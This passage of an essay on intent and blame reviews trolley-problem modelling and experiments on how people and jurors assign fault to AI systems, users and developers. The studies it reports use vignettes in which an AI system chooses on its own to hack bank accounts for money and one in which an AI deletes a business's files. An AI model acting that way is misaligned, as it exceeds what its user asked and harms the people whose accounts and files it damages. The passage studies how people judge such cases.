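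The published settings imply that, before seeing Hank throw the switch, the observer gives an 81% chance that he values the lives on both tracks, a 10% chance that he wants everyone dead and a 4% chance that he wants only the people on the side track dead. In the remaining cases, he wants only the people on the main track dead. The model also lets people weigh lives imprecisely, so even if Hank values everyone, he has a one-in-six chance of diverting the trolley from one person towards five.

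The model predicts whether people will find his action permissible by giving a weight of 0.8 to the inferred intention and 0.2 to the difference between lives saved and lost. The equations give approximately these results:

| People on the tracks | Probability that Hank meant to kill | Predicted probability of "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| Five on the main track, one on the side track | 8% | 0.81 |
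| One on the main track, five on the side track | 49% | 0.22 |

The change in the number of lives accounts directly for only about 0.11 of the fall in permissibility. The rest comes from what the choice suggests about Hank.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed them 11 layouts, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. For each layout, participants answered three yes-or-no questions: whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank threw it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he threw it in order to save those on the main track. They also rated Hank on a scale from valuing all lives equally to valuing only loved ones.

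Participants found the action more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They were more willing to let Hank sacrifice two strangers for his brother than for another stranger, and they inferred that he was following a norm of putting loved ones first. In every layout, they were more likely to say that he acted to save people than to kill. The model's predictions correlated strongly with their answers, at 0.97 with five adjustable settings and 0.95 with three. The predictions therefore rose and fell with the answers, but they did not necessarily match them exactly. The paper does not report a test of the same settings on new participants.

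The fit also provides little evidence about how people distinguish a means from a side effect. All 11 layouts used an ordinary side track, where killing the people on it never helps save the others. For the loop, the model implies that the agent intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend his death, and the researchers compared this only with earlier findings about permissibility. They also did not test participants on a third design, in which one switch sends the trolley towards five people and a second can then divert it onto an empty track. Someone who throws the first switch should be judged by whether he plans to throw the second, and the model can represent such a plan.

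The wording of the questions also matters. "In order to kill" refers to a person's aim, while Knobe's "intentionally" can cover more. Someone could consistently say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but did not start the programme in order to harm it. So the two experiments are compatible, and a definition of direct intent can correctly predict answers to one question but not the other.

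None of these stories involved a harm as unlikely as the deaths from Ashton's bomb. The closest evidence is a 2008 study by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe. People judged how wrong an action was largely by the agent's state of mind, but how much punishment it deserved also depended on what the action caused. If this extends to the plane case, people would think a bomber whose device fails is almost as wicked as one who succeeds, but would punish him less.

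### When an AI system chooses the crime

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people divide responsibility between an AI system and its user. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system adopts a harmful goal or method that its user did not ask for. In all five of their studies, someone loses money because an AI system or a person hacks bank accounts.

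In the main comparison, each participant read one of three versions. Participants rated the user and the AI system from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the loss, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome.

| Version | Causation: user / AI | Blame: user / AI | Foreseeability: user / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
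| AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |

The gap in blame was about one standard deviation of the individual differences in the misuse version and about half a standard deviation in the other two versions. The reported group sizes add up to 162, but the researchers recruited 159 people. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gaps.

Choosing the method made a large difference, and choosing the goal as well added almost nothing. This is compatible with treating means as intended, along with ends. People also rated the AI system higher on foreseeability when it had chosen to hack than when the user had ordered it to, although it made the same transfers in both cases. They may therefore infer foresight partly from who made the decision rather than assess it separately. The evidence is mixed, since the difference was not significant in a later study that added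 the system's developer to the story.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so the AI system gave the instructions and a person carried them out. The table combines those results with the earlier ones to show how much blame people and AI systems each received for doing the same thing.

| Role | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders someone to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Obeys the order to hack | 87 | 47 |
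| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Asked only for money, chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

The human received more blame in every role. The gap was widest for obeying an order, perhaps because people think only the human can refuse. These comparisons use separate groups of participants, and the pattern may not hold in other settings. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and other research in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same farming decision.

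When the story included a developer, participants gave the developer a large causal role and lowered their ratings of the user, but their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. They judged a developer who had skipped security tests much like one who had found the danger and released the system anyway. A lawyer might call the first negligent and the second reckless. However, the user was malicious in only one of these versions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of what the developer knew.

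The way a story describes the software can affect how much people blame its user. Another study replaced the AI system with two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his average blame rating fell from 50 to 28 and his causal rating from 51 to 25, although his conduct had not changed. A defence lawyer could therefore benefit from describing an AI agent as many separate parts. People's judgements of blame seem to share a weakness with formal definitions of intent, which can give different results when a modeller divides an outcome into more variables.

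The hacking was always a means of getting money, and Carro and Lagnado did not ask whether the AI system intended the losses. Their studies therefore do not show how people would judge a harm that a system foresees but does not use as a means. A more direct test would give the chairman's role to a program and vary whether its plan harms or helps the environment.

### Where jurors put an AI system's fault

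Jurors may want to blame an AI system even though it cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four civil cases about accidental harm. In one case, an AI system deletes a business's files after the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself.

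Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one. They did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. For example, they gave the system some fault in 37% of answers about the deleted files but only 10% of answers about a harmful weight-loss plan. People who thought the AI systems they use have more of a mind were at most slightly more likely to blame the one in the story, with correlations of about 0.1.

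The researchers then told everyone that the AI system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. Moving the system's share to the deployer would have made the new figures 10%, 55% and 35%, while scaling up the remaining shares in proportion would have made them about 12%, 47% and 41%. The juror instead chose 25%, 30% and 45%, which gave the deployer less fault than before.

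When jurors could no longer blame the AI system, some of its fault moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. Much of this was proportional scaling, which does not suggest that jurors had changed their minds about who was more at fault. After allowing for scaling, the figure was 27%. Some of that may be random variation, because no group divided the fault twice with the AI system available both times. Any increase in the victim's share can still reduce his compensation, whatever the reason.

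Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust their findings when they know the legal consequences. Under one of the rules, a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing. Learning about such a rule raised the share of findings on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), though none of the four rules had a significant effect on its own. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to receive compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

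A finding of intent can matter even more, since it may decide whether a killing is murder or manslaughter. The small effect in these civil cases is mildly reassuring, but they were all accidents, so jurors did not have to decide what anyone intended. Knobe's readers had no verdict or sentence to consider, but whether the side effect was harmful still changed what most of them called intentional.
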